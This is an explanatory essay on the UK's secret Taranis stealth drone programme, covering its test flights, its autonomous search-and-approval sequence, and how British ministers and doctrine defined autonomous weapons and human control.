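# The secrecy around BAE Systems' Taranis drone and its autonomy

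## What Taranis was and what was kept secret

Taranis was a British demonstrator, a drone built to test technology rather than enter service. Only one was built, a tailless, jet-powered stealth aircraft about the size of the Hawk jet in which Royal Air Force pilots train. BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, announced the project in December 2006, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) unveiled the finished aircraft in July 2010 at BAE's factory in Warton, Lancashire. The MOD wanted to learn whether Britain could build an unmanned combat aircraft (UCAV or UCAS in the trade press), a drone designed to carry out attacks. According to the MOD's *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view*, the eventual goal was an autonomous stealth aircraft that could strike precisely at long range, "even in another continent".

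Taranis was contentious because of its autonomy. Its designers said it could find and destroy targets without human intervention, Jonathan Owen reported in *The Few become none* (Independent, February 2014). The MOD promised that people would always stay in control. Campaigners who feared a step towards weapons that choose their own targets could not check this promise because most details of the technology were secret.

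BAE led the work and handled the stealth features, systems integration and control infrastructure. It developed the autonomy with QinetiQ, a British defence technology company. Rolls-Royce adapted the Hawk's Adour engine, and GE Aviation (formerly Smiths Aerospace) worked on the flight systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft*, published on 5 February 2014, reports that the project involved 250 British companies and 1.5 million hours of labour.

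The MOD and industry shared the cost, though the MOD's account gives no split. Owen put the budget at £124.5 million when the project began in 2006 and £185 million by February 2014, a rise of about half. A trade-press report from the same month, republished on a German site as *Großbritannien bricht Schweigen über Taranis Test*, started from a higher original projection of £140 million. In it Nigel Whitehead, a BAE managing director, explained the growth by "opportunities to expand the nature of what we were testing", without saying what the extra tests were. By July 2016 spending had passed £200 million, and another £40 million was likely, according to AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described*. (AIN is an aviation news service that followed the programme closely.)

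Only a few scientists and engineers ever had full access to the aircraft, and workers at Warton had to sign the Official Secrets Act. It was unclear to everyone else whether Taranis had flown, where and how often, how stealthy it was, and what it could do by itself. Different people revealed some of the answers at different times, but others never came out.

### Whether it had flown, and where

The first flight was late. When BAE began work in 2007, it promised a flight in 2010, and at the unveiling the MOD expected one in 2011. By June 2012, BAE was forecasting 2013 in *Taranis passes the test* (2012). Neither BAE nor the MOD had explained the delays when AIN published *The British UCAS Has Flown–In Secret* (2013).

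BAE told investors on 1 August 2013 that Taranis would take off in the second half of the year, but the company and the MOD kept the flight itself quiet. In April 2013 the aircraft had taxied along the runway at Warton in daylight. Aviation Week's *Taranis…Out of the Black* calls it surprising that the enthusiasts who gather at the airfield fence missed the test. An RAF transport plane then carried Taranis to the test range. It made its first flight at 9.08 am on Saturday 10 August 2013, under the command of the BAE test pilot Bob Fraser, and flew for about 15 minutes.

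The public did not hear of the flight for nearly eleven weeks. The news came in the MOD's written evidence to a House of Commons Defence Committee inquiry into military drones, published on 25 October 2013. In a single sentence on the subject, the MOD stated that ground tests had begun in 2010 and that "flight trials took place in 2013". FlightGlobal noticed the line and asked for more, but the MOD replied that further comment would be inappropriate until the trials were complete. Aviation Week later wrote that the ministry had revealed the flights "unwittingly". The MOD did not confirm this interpretation, but it may be right, since the ministry had prepared no announcement to go with the sentence. The MOD and BAE gave the flight's date and duration and showed the first film of the aircraft in the air at a London briefing on 5 February 2014.

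The test location leaked before Taranis first flew. In January 2013, Australian Aviation's *God of thunder descends on Australia* (2013) relayed newspaper reports that the tests would take place in the Australian outback. By October, AIN was naming the Woomera test range in South Australia as fact, and FlightGlobal noted that BAE had already flown four other drones there. The MOD would still say only that the range was "undisclosed". Shephard Media's *UK sheds light on Taranis* reported that nobody at the February 2014 briefing could comment on the location. But the officials handed out video, and World of Aviation's *BAE Taranis UCAV breaks cover* (2014) identified the site as most likely Woomera from the terrain and runway.

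In July 2014 the MOD was still forbidding BAE to name the range, according to AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator*. Official acknowledgement came from Australia on 5 November 2014, when Air Commodore Stephen Osborne mentioned that the MOD had flown Taranis "at Woomera in August last year". He was speaking at an Australian air force event about changes to the running of the range. World of Aviation's *Air Force reveals Woomera reorganisation* (2014) reported the remark the same day, and Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Australian official confirms Taranis test location* treated it as the end of the MOD's classification. Osborne spoke almost fifteen months after the first flight and nearly twenty-two months after the press had first pointed to Australia.

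Once Woomera was publicly known as the test site, BAE's engineers discussed the choice openly. Jon Wiggall, the flight test manager, told an audience at the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2016 that the team had picked an empty area so that it "only had to prove that we could stay within it". Woomera also had its own runway and little electromagnetic interference. Australia's defence department gave a Senate committee similar reasons, saying that few people live there and few aircraft fly over it.

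### How often it flew, how well it hid, and what it did alone

Taranis flew in three rounds of tests, all in Australia. In the first, which began with the flight of 10 August 2013, the aircraft carried a conventional measuring boom on its nose and blade antennas that stuck out from the body. Both help with testing but make the aircraft less stealthy. In the second round, from late 2013 to January 2014, the boom was gone and the aircraft flew in what BAE called a "fully stealthy configuration". The third ended in August 2015, and almost nothing about it is public. The Aviation Week journalist Tony Osborne reported in *U.K.’s Taranis UAV Completes Third Flight-Test Round* that the trials were over and that no details had been released. The three BAE staff who spoke to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2016, about a year later, did not have the MOD's permission to discuss that round. They also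 told AIN that a fourth round was possible.

BAE released a few details about the flights but never the total number. The second flight took place a week after the first, and the longest of the early ones lasted about an hour. Whitehead refused to say how many there had been when reporters asked in February 2014. At the Farnborough Airshow that July, Chris Garside, the company's engineering director for future combat aircraft, also refused to give the number of flights or the hours in the air. The 2016 talk included a diagram of the second flight with all 47 of its waypoints, but AIN's account of it gives no total.

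The greater openness about Neuron is awkward for the MOD. Neuron was a stealth drone demonstrator with similar aims, which the French company Dassault Aviation built with partners from several European countries. It first flew on 1 December 2012, about eight months before Taranis. Its seven main contractors were free to discuss their roles and technical solutions, and visitors to the Paris Air Show in June 2013 could see the aircraft, though under tight restrictions. At Farnborough in July 2014, the same week that Garside declined to give a number, Dassault's chief executive Eric Trappier told AIN that Neuron had flown 50 times and would next drop a weapon, in Sweden. Garside would not discuss weapons, although AIN understood that the British programme had no weapon drop planned.

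The makers of Neuron, another stealth demonstrator, published a flight count without apparent harm. It is hard to see how an enemy could use the number of Taranis flights to find the aircraft on radar, and it is up to the MOD to explain why it withheld that number. The MOD may have had a reason, since Taranis may have had secrets that Neuron lacked. Neuron also had partners in several countries, and so had more people to keep informed and more taxpayers to satisfy.

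Taranis's stealth performance is the easiest secret to understand and the one that has been kept best. Stealth is usually measured by radar cross-section, which is how large an object appears to a radar. BAE Systems measured the aircraft's radar cross-section on the ground at Warton in 2012 and announced that it had met and perhaps exceeded "extremely challenging targets" set by the MOD and industry. The announcement did not include the targets. Two years later the company told reporters at Farnborough that Taranis was "virtually invisible to radar". FlightGlobal reported this along with Garside's comment that the sensors replacing the nose boom had "very little impact" on the radar cross-section. These are all the manufacturer's own claims, and none includes a figure that outsiders could test.

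A few engineering details emerged. In 2014 Garside said that the team had replaced some of the ordinary antennas with "signature control variants", but did not make clear whether these lay flush with the skin or folded away. By 2016 his colleagues were willing to say that they lay flush. Conrad Banks of Rolls-Royce described a wide, flat "letterbox" exhaust, made of a titanium alloy and shaped to hide the engine's heat and reflect little radar. He would not discuss the exact shape of the exhaust or air intake.

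The MOD was open about its ambition for autonomy but slow to give details. It had used the word "autonomous" at the unveiling in 2010. In April 2014 the Labour MP Tom Watson asked whether anyone had tested the ability of Taranis "to identify or strike targets autonomously", in South Australia or elsewhere. UKPOL's *Tom Watson* (2014) reproduces the reply from the defence minister Philip Dunne, who did not answer yes or no. He said that he was withholding the trial locations and that the MOD had no plans for weapons that operate without human control. Three months later Garside took reporters at Farnborough through a simulated attack mission from take-off to landing. In December the MOD answered a written request about targeting, and in 2016 the BAE engineers explained the aircraft's flight modes.

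### The reasons for the secrecy

Officials gave a few brief reasons for the secrecy. In October 2013 the MOD first said that it wanted to finish the initial trials before commenting. That fits the February 2014 release fairly well, but it cannot explain why BAE's engineers were still unable to talk about the third round long after it ended. At the February briefing Dunne cited "military reasons", and told reporters that Taranis had "some technological advantages that this country wants to keep control of". In his answer to Watson he withheld the locations "for the purpose of safeguarding national security".

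Dunne did not say which advantages he meant, so what follows is inference from the technology, not an official statement. How much radar energy a stealth aircraft reflects depends heavily on its shape and openings, so an adversary who knew the form of the intake, exhaust and antennas could estimate how the aircraft would appear on radar from different angles. In July 2014 Banks would not discuss the geometry of the intake or exhaust, and Garside did not say what form the new antennas took. The same reasoning can be stretched to the location, since someone who knew the range and the dates could try to watch the flights or record the radio signals. By 2014, however, the trade press had published the name of the range.

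Diplomacy and embarrassment are two other possible motives, but the evidence for them is thin. Britain and France announced on 31 January 2014 that they would work together on the next stage of a future combat aircraft, and AIN's *UK Finally Reveals Flight Trials of Taranis UCAS* (2014) places the government's permission to publish directly after that agreement. Officials told Aviation Week that there was no direct link. As for embarrassment, AIN reported in 2013 that British commanders were sensitive to talk of "killer drone wars", and the MOD disliked the word "unmanned" because it might make people doubt the level of human control. But a ministry that mainly wanted to keep autonomy out of the news is unlikely to have advertised an autonomous combat aircraft in 2010.

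Campaigners' complaints about official secrecy in these years often concerned another aircraft, the Reaper, an American-made armed drone that the RAF was flying over Afghanistan. In January 2013 the campaign group Drone Wars UK protested that the MOD was refusing requests for information "point-blank". Its article mentioned the coming Taranis flight, but the example it gave was a question from Watson about the accuracy of British drone strikes. Chris Cole, who runs the group, later took a refusal to the Information Rights Tribunal. He had made a freedom of information (FOI) request asking where the Reapers were based. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, public bodies must answer such requests unless an exemption applies, and the MOD had relied on the exemption for defence, among others.

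Dunne's reply to Watson is therefore the clearest formal refusal about Taranis itself, and it expressly withheld the location. No FOI refusal about the aircraft has come to light. In response to the only request about its trials whose outcome is public, the UK Ministry of Defence (2014) gave a direct answer about autonomous targeting on 1 December 2014, less than four weeks after the question and eight months after Watson had failed to get one.

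## Detecting, selecting and attacking a target in the flight trials

The person who wrote to the MOD in November 2014 asked whether its tests of Taranis had included "the autonomous detection, selection or engagement of targets". Detection means finding a possible target, selection means choosing it for attack, and engagement means attacking it. For example, a drone's software detects a possible target when it marks a shape on an airfield as a probable aircraft shelter. A person or program then selects the shelter by deciding that it should be hit. A machine can do one of these jobs while people do the others, so it means little to call an attack drone "autonomous" without saying which jobs it does.

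Almost all the public evidence about which tasks Taranis performed itself and which people performed comes from BAE and the MOD. It consists mainly of a BAE graphic from before the first flight, a press briefing in July 2014, the MOD's reply that December and a lecture in May 2016. These sources agree on the main point, that the aircraft searched by itself and a person had to approve any attack. They differ slightly on how much the aircraft had already determined when it requested approval.

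### The three flight modes

Wiggall, the flight test manager, said in the 2016 lecture that Taranis had automatic, autonomous and manual modes. He was describing the first two rounds of flights, the only ones he was free to discuss.

Automatic mode worked like an autopilot. The aircraft followed a list of waypoints that people had planned on the ground beforehand, each with settings such as speed, altitude and turn radius. According to AIN, the waypoints also controlled when the landing gear went up or down, and the distance between them determined how quickly the aircraft adjusted. The second test flight had 47 waypoints. *Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018), a study for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, explains that Taranis used this mode to take off, land and do most of its ordinary flying.

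In autonomous mode the aircraft planned its own route within a set box of airspace while its sensor searched for targets. It could enter and leave the mode only at specified waypoints. Wiggall said that Taranis "thinks for itself" in this mode. In practice the software calculated a path within limits from the mission plan, whereas in automatic mode it would have followed a list of points. The aircraft kept flying until it finished the mission or the ground crew recalled it.

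Manual mode was the backup for bringing the aircraft home if something went wrong. The team never needed it for that, but switched it on for 90 seconds so that the test pilots could check that Taranis handled as it had in the simulator.

The mode names describe how the aircraft navigated, so a report that Taranis flew "in autonomous mode" means that it chose its own path and searched by itself, not necessarily that it could attack by itself.

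### One search sortie

Before take-off on a search sortie, people set the waypoints, the boundary of the search box and the criteria for counting an object as a possible target. Taranis then taxied, took off and flew to the box in automatic mode.

At the entry waypoint the aircraft switched to autonomous mode and then decided for itself where to fly. To make this harder, the test team would insert a "pop-up" threat, such as a surface-to-air missile system, and watch whether the aircraft found a way round it. The aircraft also chose the new route itself. AIN describes the test but gives no success rate. According to Aviation Week's report of the July 2014 briefing, reposted by the Norwegian blog Grams Luftfartsblogg as *Farnborough- UAV* (2014), the aircraft could deal with such threats at every stage of a flight.

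The sensor searched for objects such as vehicles or aircraft shelters, and the software checked whether each object it detected met criteria that people had set in advance. When it found a match, Taranis sent an image to the ground station. BAE did not publish the criteria. It also declined to discuss how the aircraft determined a target's position, which Live Science's *Top-Secret British Combat Drone Gets Test Run* identifies as one of the abilities under test.

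The mission commander, in the ground station, then looked at the image and judged whether the target was valid. The commander worked alongside ten other people, including a pilot, a sensor operator and a range safety officer. No simulated attack went ahead without the commander's approval. This rule mattered for lost radio links as well as bad matches, because a turn could put part of the aircraft between its antenna and the ground station and block the signal. If the aircraft really needed explicit approval, a lost link would have meant no attack.

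Once the commander approved, Taranis took over again. It set up an attack profile (its path and manoeuvres) and flew a simulated attack. No source reports that Taranis ever released a weapon. It then carried out a damage assessment, but with nothing dropped there was no damage to find, so this step could test the procedure but hardly its accuracy. Taranis needed new approval from a person to attack again. Otherwise it could keep searching, or leave the box and fly home along its waypoints.

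The order of events is clearer than how well the aircraft could detect targets. Garside, the BAE engineering director, told reporters in July 2014 that the team had taken sensor testing "to a certain level". FlightGlobal reported that Taranis found its target with "representative sensors", which suggests stand-ins for the equipment a combat aircraft would carry. BAE gave no figures for missed targets or false matches. Although the trials are good evidence that the whole sequence worked, they are therefore poor evidence that the software could tell a missile launcher from a lorry.

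### Where BAE's accounts differ

BAE planned from the beginning for Taranis to request approval late in its mission. While programmers were still writing the software, Christopher Allam, then the project director, described the design in an interview for *Cyberjet Prepares For Smart Soaring*, published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications. Taranis would taxi, take off, plot a course and locate a target with no human interaction. It would then contact the ground for verification and approval. Once approved, it would attack "autonomously" and return to base.

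BAE Systems' *Taranis*, a graphic that BAE issued before the flights, gives people a larger role. Its first panel shows the aircraft flying to the search area along a "three-dimensional corridor in the sky" that people had programmed, and passing intelligence to mission command. When the aircraft identifies a target, mission command verifies it. The aircraft then carries out a simulated firing on mission command's authority and flies home by the programmed route. According to the text, a trained ground crew will be in control "at all times". The graphic leaves out the aircraft's own route planning in the search area, the attack profile, the damage assessment and any second attack.

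At the July 2014 briefing, Garside said the second round of flights had included "a realistic operational scenario". In it, Taranis worked out how to enter, search and leave the target area, found and located a target, generated an attack profile, made a simulated attack, assessed the damage, attacked again and went on searching. AIN added that the aircraft could create its own path to the target but "seeks approval". Garside gave Aviation Week a stronger assurance that "the system will always ensure there's a ground commander in the loop". Here, "in the loop" means that the system cannot attack until a person approves.

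The reports of Garside's briefing and Wiggall's lecture differ on when the approval came. FlightGlobal reported from the briefing that Taranis generated an attack profile and then put it to an operator for approval. AIN reported from the lecture that the aircraft set up the attack profile "if—and only if" the mission commander approved an image of the target. Aviation Week's account is closer to Wiggall's, with the aircraft sending back the target's identity and location and a person giving "positive consent" before it goes into attack mode.

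This affects what the commander is approving. A commander who sees the attack profile can object to the target and also to the planned attack, whose direction and timing can make a large difference to people nearby. If the commander sees only the image, they approve the target and leave the rest to the software. But a bare image may be easier to refuse than a finished plan, so the FlightGlobal order is not better in every way.

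Garside and Wiggall were both talking about the first two rounds of flights, so a change to the aircraft cannot explain the difference. There may have been two approvals, since BAE's graphic lists two jobs for the mission commander, to "verify targets" and to "authorise simulated weapons release". If one came before the attack profile and the other after it, both reports would be right. But neither Garside nor Wiggall describes two separate approvals for a single attack in any of the reports. A journalist could also have introduced the difference by compressing a long briefing into a sentence.

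### What the MOD said it had tested

The Ministry of Defence confirmed in its reply of 1 December 2014 (FOI2014/06813) that it had tested the automatic detection of potential targets, both in flight and in the laboratory. It said it had not tested autonomous selection or engagement, "as these would contravene MOD policy". It referred the requester to its 2011 doctrine on unmanned systems and to a minister's statement in the House of Lords for the policy.

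The MOD's reply fits what BAE's engineers described. Software found the possible targets, and a person decided whether to attack them. But the letter asked about "autonomous" detection, and the MOD confirmed "automatic" detection. By Wiggall's account, the search took place in autonomous mode. The MOD did not explain the change in wording. It may have wanted to keep "autonomous" for things its policy ruled out.

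After a person approved the simulated attack, Taranis set it up and flew it autonomously, in the ordinary sense of the word. The MOD's denial of autonomous engagement is therefore correct only if the term means attacking without a person's approval. That is a reasonable meaning and probably the one the letter-writer intended, but a reader could take the reply to mean that a human pilot flew the attack run.

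The letter's question and the MOD's answer were only about tests. The MOD did not say whether the software could have carried on if somebody had removed the approval step.

The MOD's answer about the earlier flights also cannot cover the third round, which took place in 2015. The MOD and BAE refused to discuss beforehand what that round would involve, according to a Defense News report republished by UAS Vision as *Taranis UCAV Set for New Flight Tests*. Pocock (2015) later wrote in *Third Series of Test Flights Completed by All-British UCAV* that a key aim, unrelated to targeting, had been to prove how little radar energy the aircraft reflected. But Garside had said in July 2014 that sensors were part of the original evaluation criteria and that BAE was discussing further trials with the ministry, so the third round could have taken detection further. If the policy that the MOD cited still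 applied, the ministry should again have stopped short of autonomous target selection, but it has made no comparable public statement about the 2015 flights.

### Whether the software was already selecting

The MOD's answer depends on a clear distinction between detecting a target and selecting one, and Taranis operated very close to the boundary. A search box might contain a missile launcher, a fuel lorry and a tractor pulling a long trailer. If the software matched only the launcher and the tractor to its criteria, the mission commander would receive images of those two. If the commander then approved the launcher and rejected the tractor, it would not be obvious whether the software or the commander had selected the launcher.

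The best case for the MOD is that the commander selected the target. The launcher was only a candidate until a person approved it, and the tractor shows that the person could refuse. The software's other mistake, missing the lorry, did not lead to an attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive then in force for American forces, similarly defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. A weapon could find, track and identify potential targets and bring them to an operator's attention, and still count as only semi-autonomous, provided that people decided which to engage. The directive did not bind Britain, but it shows that the MOD was not using an eccentric definition to make Taranis look harmless. And if all filtering counted as selection, a fighter pilot's radar would be selecting targets whenever it removed clutter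 from the screen.

The opposing argument is that the software had done most of the choosing before the commander saw anything. It picked which objects in the box a person would consider, so the commander no longer decided what to attack, if anything, but only whether the object presented was acceptable. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) treats this kind of arrangement as selection by the machine. Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on these weapons. The paper ranks human control on five levels. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3, the "program selects target and a human must approve before attack", which is very close to Wiggall's description of Taranis. At level 5, no human takes part.

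Sharkey considers level 3 unacceptable because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and not look for evidence against it. The paper cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who had only to approve them became significantly less accurate. Sharkey also warns that people in a hurry treat what they can see as all there is. They may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. A picture that Taranis took of a matching object could likewise leave out whatever made the attack wrong.

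These are good reasons to doubt that human approval is always a meaningful check, but they do not show that the Taranis commander's approval had no effect. Sharkey's own scale separates level 3 from level 5, and the Cummings experiment involved a different task. Nobody has published how long the commander had to decide or how often the commander refused.

Writing the criteria before take-off did not amount to selecting the target. The current American rules, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), allow a semi-autonomous weapon to engage a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. "Aircraft shelters inside this box" looks much more like a type than a particular group. By that test, a person selected the target only when the commander approved it individually,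 and without that approval Taranis would have been selecting.

The 2023 version also changed the definition of target selection from the "determination" to the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds closer to what the Taranis software did. The change deserves little weight, because the same glossary still lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets and show them to an operator. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons remains unsettled even in Washington, where a White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

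The MOD's answer holds up if selection means the final decision to attack, which is the more usual meaning. How much the software's earlier choices mattered depends on what else the commander could see. A commander with live pictures of the whole area could have noticed the lorry or checked what was behind the launcher, but one with a single image could do little except approve or refuse the attack. Allam had described a system that could range from streaming sensor data to the operator in real time to transmitting only when necessary, to save bandwidth or stay hidden. Wiggall spoke of an image. Aviation Week explained the automation as a way to rely less on radio links that could give a stealth aircraft away. The person approving targets would probably see the least when the aircraft was deep in enemy territory, where it would be most useful.

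## What ministers and officials meant by human control

When the UK Ministry of Defence unveiled Taranis in July 2010, it said the aircraft would test the possibility of the "first ever autonomous" stealth combat drone. In the next sentence it promised that any such aircraft in service would "at all times be under the control of highly trained military crews". Both statements could be true because "autonomous" described how the aircraft would fly and search, while "control" described who would be in charge of it. As the test flights later showed, a drone that plans its own route can still need a person's permission to attack.

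However, the promise covered only future aircraft in service, not the demonstrator, and the MOD did not say what counted as control. Control could mean that a crew approved each attack, or only that it set limits before take-off and left the rest to the software. Over the next few years, ministers and officials used the word in both senses.

### The military meaning of "autonomous"

Eight months after Taranis was unveiled, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) published *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), also known as JDN 2/11, a doctrine note that set out terms for all three armed services. Under those terms, Taranis was not autonomous. The note was partly a discussion paper, and the MOD wrote in the preface that it "does not describe a position of consensus".

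The note defines an automated system as one "programmed to logically follow a pre-defined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict the result. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It can choose between several possible actions "without depending on human oversight and control", even if people are still supervising it. A drone that searches a box of airspace and reports anything shaped like a missile launcher is automated. A drone with orders to keep a convoy safe would be autonomous if it could work out for itself whether to warn the drivers or attack the launcher.

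The MOD set a very high standard for autonomy in its note, writing that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must understand a situation as well as a person does. It concluded that no drone in service or in development qualified. It classed a machine that followed a set of rules, however elaborate, as automated. Taranis was in development at the time, and the note's entry on it lists "automation" among the technologies on trial.

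The MOD also warned that companies "may describe their systems to be autonomous" when those systems do not meet the military definition. BAE's website, for instance, described its Mantis drone as "able to think for itself". But the MOD had used "autonomous" just as loosely when it announced Taranis.

The MOD preferred the term "unmanned aircraft" within the services, but thought it could mislead "an uninformed audience" about how much control people had. It therefore advised that staff might say "remotely piloted aircraft" when talking to the media. This was more accurate for the Reaper, which a crew flew from the ground. It would have been a poor description of Taranis, because the note defines a remotely piloted aircraft as one "flown remotely by a pilot", and Taranis normally followed waypoints or planned its own path.

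The passage most relevant to Taranis describes a mission much like its trials, in which a drone watches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who can authorise an attack. The MOD wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its sensor data without human approval. It said this would be "entirely legal" if the control system could properly apply the law of armed conflict and satisfy the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how armed forces may use force.

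The MOD acknowledged that this condition is demanding. The law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The MOD thought a machine would probably need artificial intelligence to make such judgements, and that testing and certifying the software would be slow and extremely expensive. Removing the approval step would be easier than building software that could lawfully do without it. The MOD added that it "currently has no intention" of developing systems without human intervention in the command and control of weapons.

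### Three promises to Parliament

In 2013 ministers said that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapons, that it had no intention of developing them, and that its weapons would always operate under human control. They often made these three statements together.

Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, distinguished automatic weapons from fully autonomous ones on 26 March 2013. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2013) reproduces the exchange from the official record. Astor compared an automatic weapon to a car's automatic transmission, which responds the same way each time. He said a fully autonomous weapon would make high-level decisions, and people might not be able to predict the results in detail. He added that the MOD "currently has no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention", and that the operation of weapons would "always—always—be under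 human control".

Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, repeated the promises in a Commons debate on 17 June 2013 (Parallel Parliament, 2013). The Labour MP Nia Griffith had asked for the debate and named Taranis as a system with some of the autonomy that worried her. Burt did not mention the aircraft in his reply. He called human control of weapons "an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority".

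The promise about possession was the easiest to keep, since Burt also said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The promise about development described the government's intentions at the time, which could change. Burt refused to turn it into a national moratorium, arguing that existing law was strong enough and that it would be wrong to deny the armed forces "legitimate and effective capabilities". Britain must "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", he said. He made the same point in a later letter, according to Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*. (Article 36 is a British campaign group that works on the control of weapons.)

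The promise of human control was the only one with no time limit, but the word "control" was vague. When the Labour MP Paul Flynn asked how existing automatic weapons differed from the ones Griffith feared, Burt replied that with a ship's missile defences "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". By that standard, nobody has to press a button for each shot. That is sensible for a gun with seconds to stop a missile, but it is much weaker than requiring a person to approve every attack.

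Astor had been firmer in a written answer on 7 March 2013, which said that no planned offensive system would have "the capability to prosecute targets without involving a human". This restricts what the machine can do, not just how its crew uses it. But Taranis was a demonstrator, so it was arguably not a "planned offensive system".

Burt and the MOD also disagreed about the law. Griffith had said that robots might never be able to meet the requirements of humanitarian law. Burt replied that she was "absolutely correct; they will not", and gave this as the reason Britain was not developing them. Yet the MOD's doctrine note, then still in force, allowed that a machine might one day attack legally without a person's approval, in which case the obstacle was only technical and better software could remove it. Article 36's *Killer Robots* had pointed out in April 2013 that the note cast doubt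 on ministers' assurances.

The paper proposed a standard of "meaningful human control" over each attack. The operator would need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects of the weapon, and would have to take a positive action to start the attack. The people responsible would have to be accountable for the outcome. Setting parameters in advance was "clearly not sufficient". The mission commander's approval in the Taranis trials met the requirement for positive action, but a single image of the target may not have been enough information.

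Astor gave the most concrete assurance on 17 November 2014, two weeks before the MOD's FOI reply about the Taranis trials. In the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014), he called meaningful human control "an emergent concept" that Britain was still working to define. He said that in British operations a person assessed each target and "every release of weapons is authorised by a human". This is a much better answer than "always under human control" because it specifies which decisions people make. But Astor was describing what British forces did at the time, and he did not promise that they would continue to do it.

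Astor added that people also "acquired" (roughly, found and located) nearly all targets. The exceptions were a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In the Taranis trials the software found the targets. An attack drone that worked the same way would have followed Astor's rule about authorisation but departed from the usual practice of having people find the targets.

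Even the word "authorised" was ambiguous. Astor said that a person had to authorise weapons release with the Phalanx gun too, although in automatic mode nobody approves each shot. If switching on the gun counts as authorising everything it then fires at, sending a drone into a search box could in principle count as authorising whatever it attacks there. Astor probably did not mean this, since he was describing a narrow group of defences against objects, not people. The rules of engagement might forbid it, and Astor had told the Lords in 2013 that these could be stricter than the law. But Britain keeps them confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

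### Taranis without the approval step

The MOD kept its demanding definition of autonomy when it replaced the 2011 note with *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2) in 2017. The new document describes fully autonomous weapons as machines that have "the ability to understand higher-level intent" and can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control. It repeats the example of a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, but leaves out the remark about the small technical step.

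The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses a much wider definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, explained the idea to a House of Lords committee in June 2023 (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A commander puts the weapon into operation in an area, and its sensors then determine exactly where and when it uses force by matching what they detect to a stored target profile, which does not require the weapon to understand anything.

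If somebody armed Taranis and removed the approval step but changed nothing else, people would still draw the search box and write the target criteria before take-off. The aircraft would then find a matching object, plan an attack and carry it out. It would be an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, because no person would intervene between the search and the attack.

However, the aircraft could fall outside the 2017 definition, because it would be following rules about shapes and boundaries without understanding why its commanders wanted the target destroyed. The MOD could call it automated and even claim that it was under human control, since the 2017 doctrine accepts automatic modes on the ground that "there is always a person involved in setting appropriate parameters".

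A Taranis without the approval step would still have conflicted with other British statements. Astor's promise about planned offensive systems would rule it out if the MOD meant it for service, and the FOI reply of December 2014 treated autonomous target selection and engagement as contrary to policy. Burt had explicitly accepted Griffith's definition of weapons that "select and engage targets" without further human intervention, which is close to the Red Cross definition, so his promise not to develop such weapons covered this aircraft. In 2017 the MOD repeated Burt's promise almost word for word, but alongside a definition that could exclude the same aircraft.

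In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, Article 36 called the doctrine note's definition of autonomy "narrow and futuristic". The group's main complaint was that the definition left the MOD free to develop weapons in which computers repeatedly chose the targets, so long as nobody claimed that the computers understood their orders.

The MOD gave several reasons for its definition. In the 2017 doctrine it complained of "inaccurate reporting and misleading debate", and said that manufacturers and other countries used the terms differently. It also thought the distinction had legal and moral consequences. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) describes a 2018 concept note that developed this argument. According to the note, even a simple mechanical device might be autonomous in a technical sense, but in an ethical or legal sense the word implied agency,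 which no machine had.

There are good reasons to choose words carefully. A wide definition takes in weapons that few people want to ban, and Moyes himself said that missile defences fitted his description but were under effective control. Calling a machine autonomous can also suggest that it, and not its commander, is responsible for what it does. But these reasons do not justify tying a promise to the narrowest meaning available. The MOD believed that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and that commanders were "highly unlikely" to want them, so promising not to develop them meant giving up very little.

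### The Lords committees and current policy

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sided with the critics. It found the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and wanted it changed within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. Army Technology, a trade publication, quoted the committee's warning that Britain could end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

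The government kept its definition. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, the MOD pointed out that the UN's expert group had not agreed on a definition either, so there was no single international standard to adopt. That was true, but many of the competing definitions were closer to one another than to Britain's. In the *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2018), Lord Browne of Ladyton complained that the government was again waiting for the experts, who had agreed on little beyond continuing their discussions. In its 2018 concept note, the MOD kept the official definition but accepted that it could be more useful to think of autonomy as a matter of degree, task by task.

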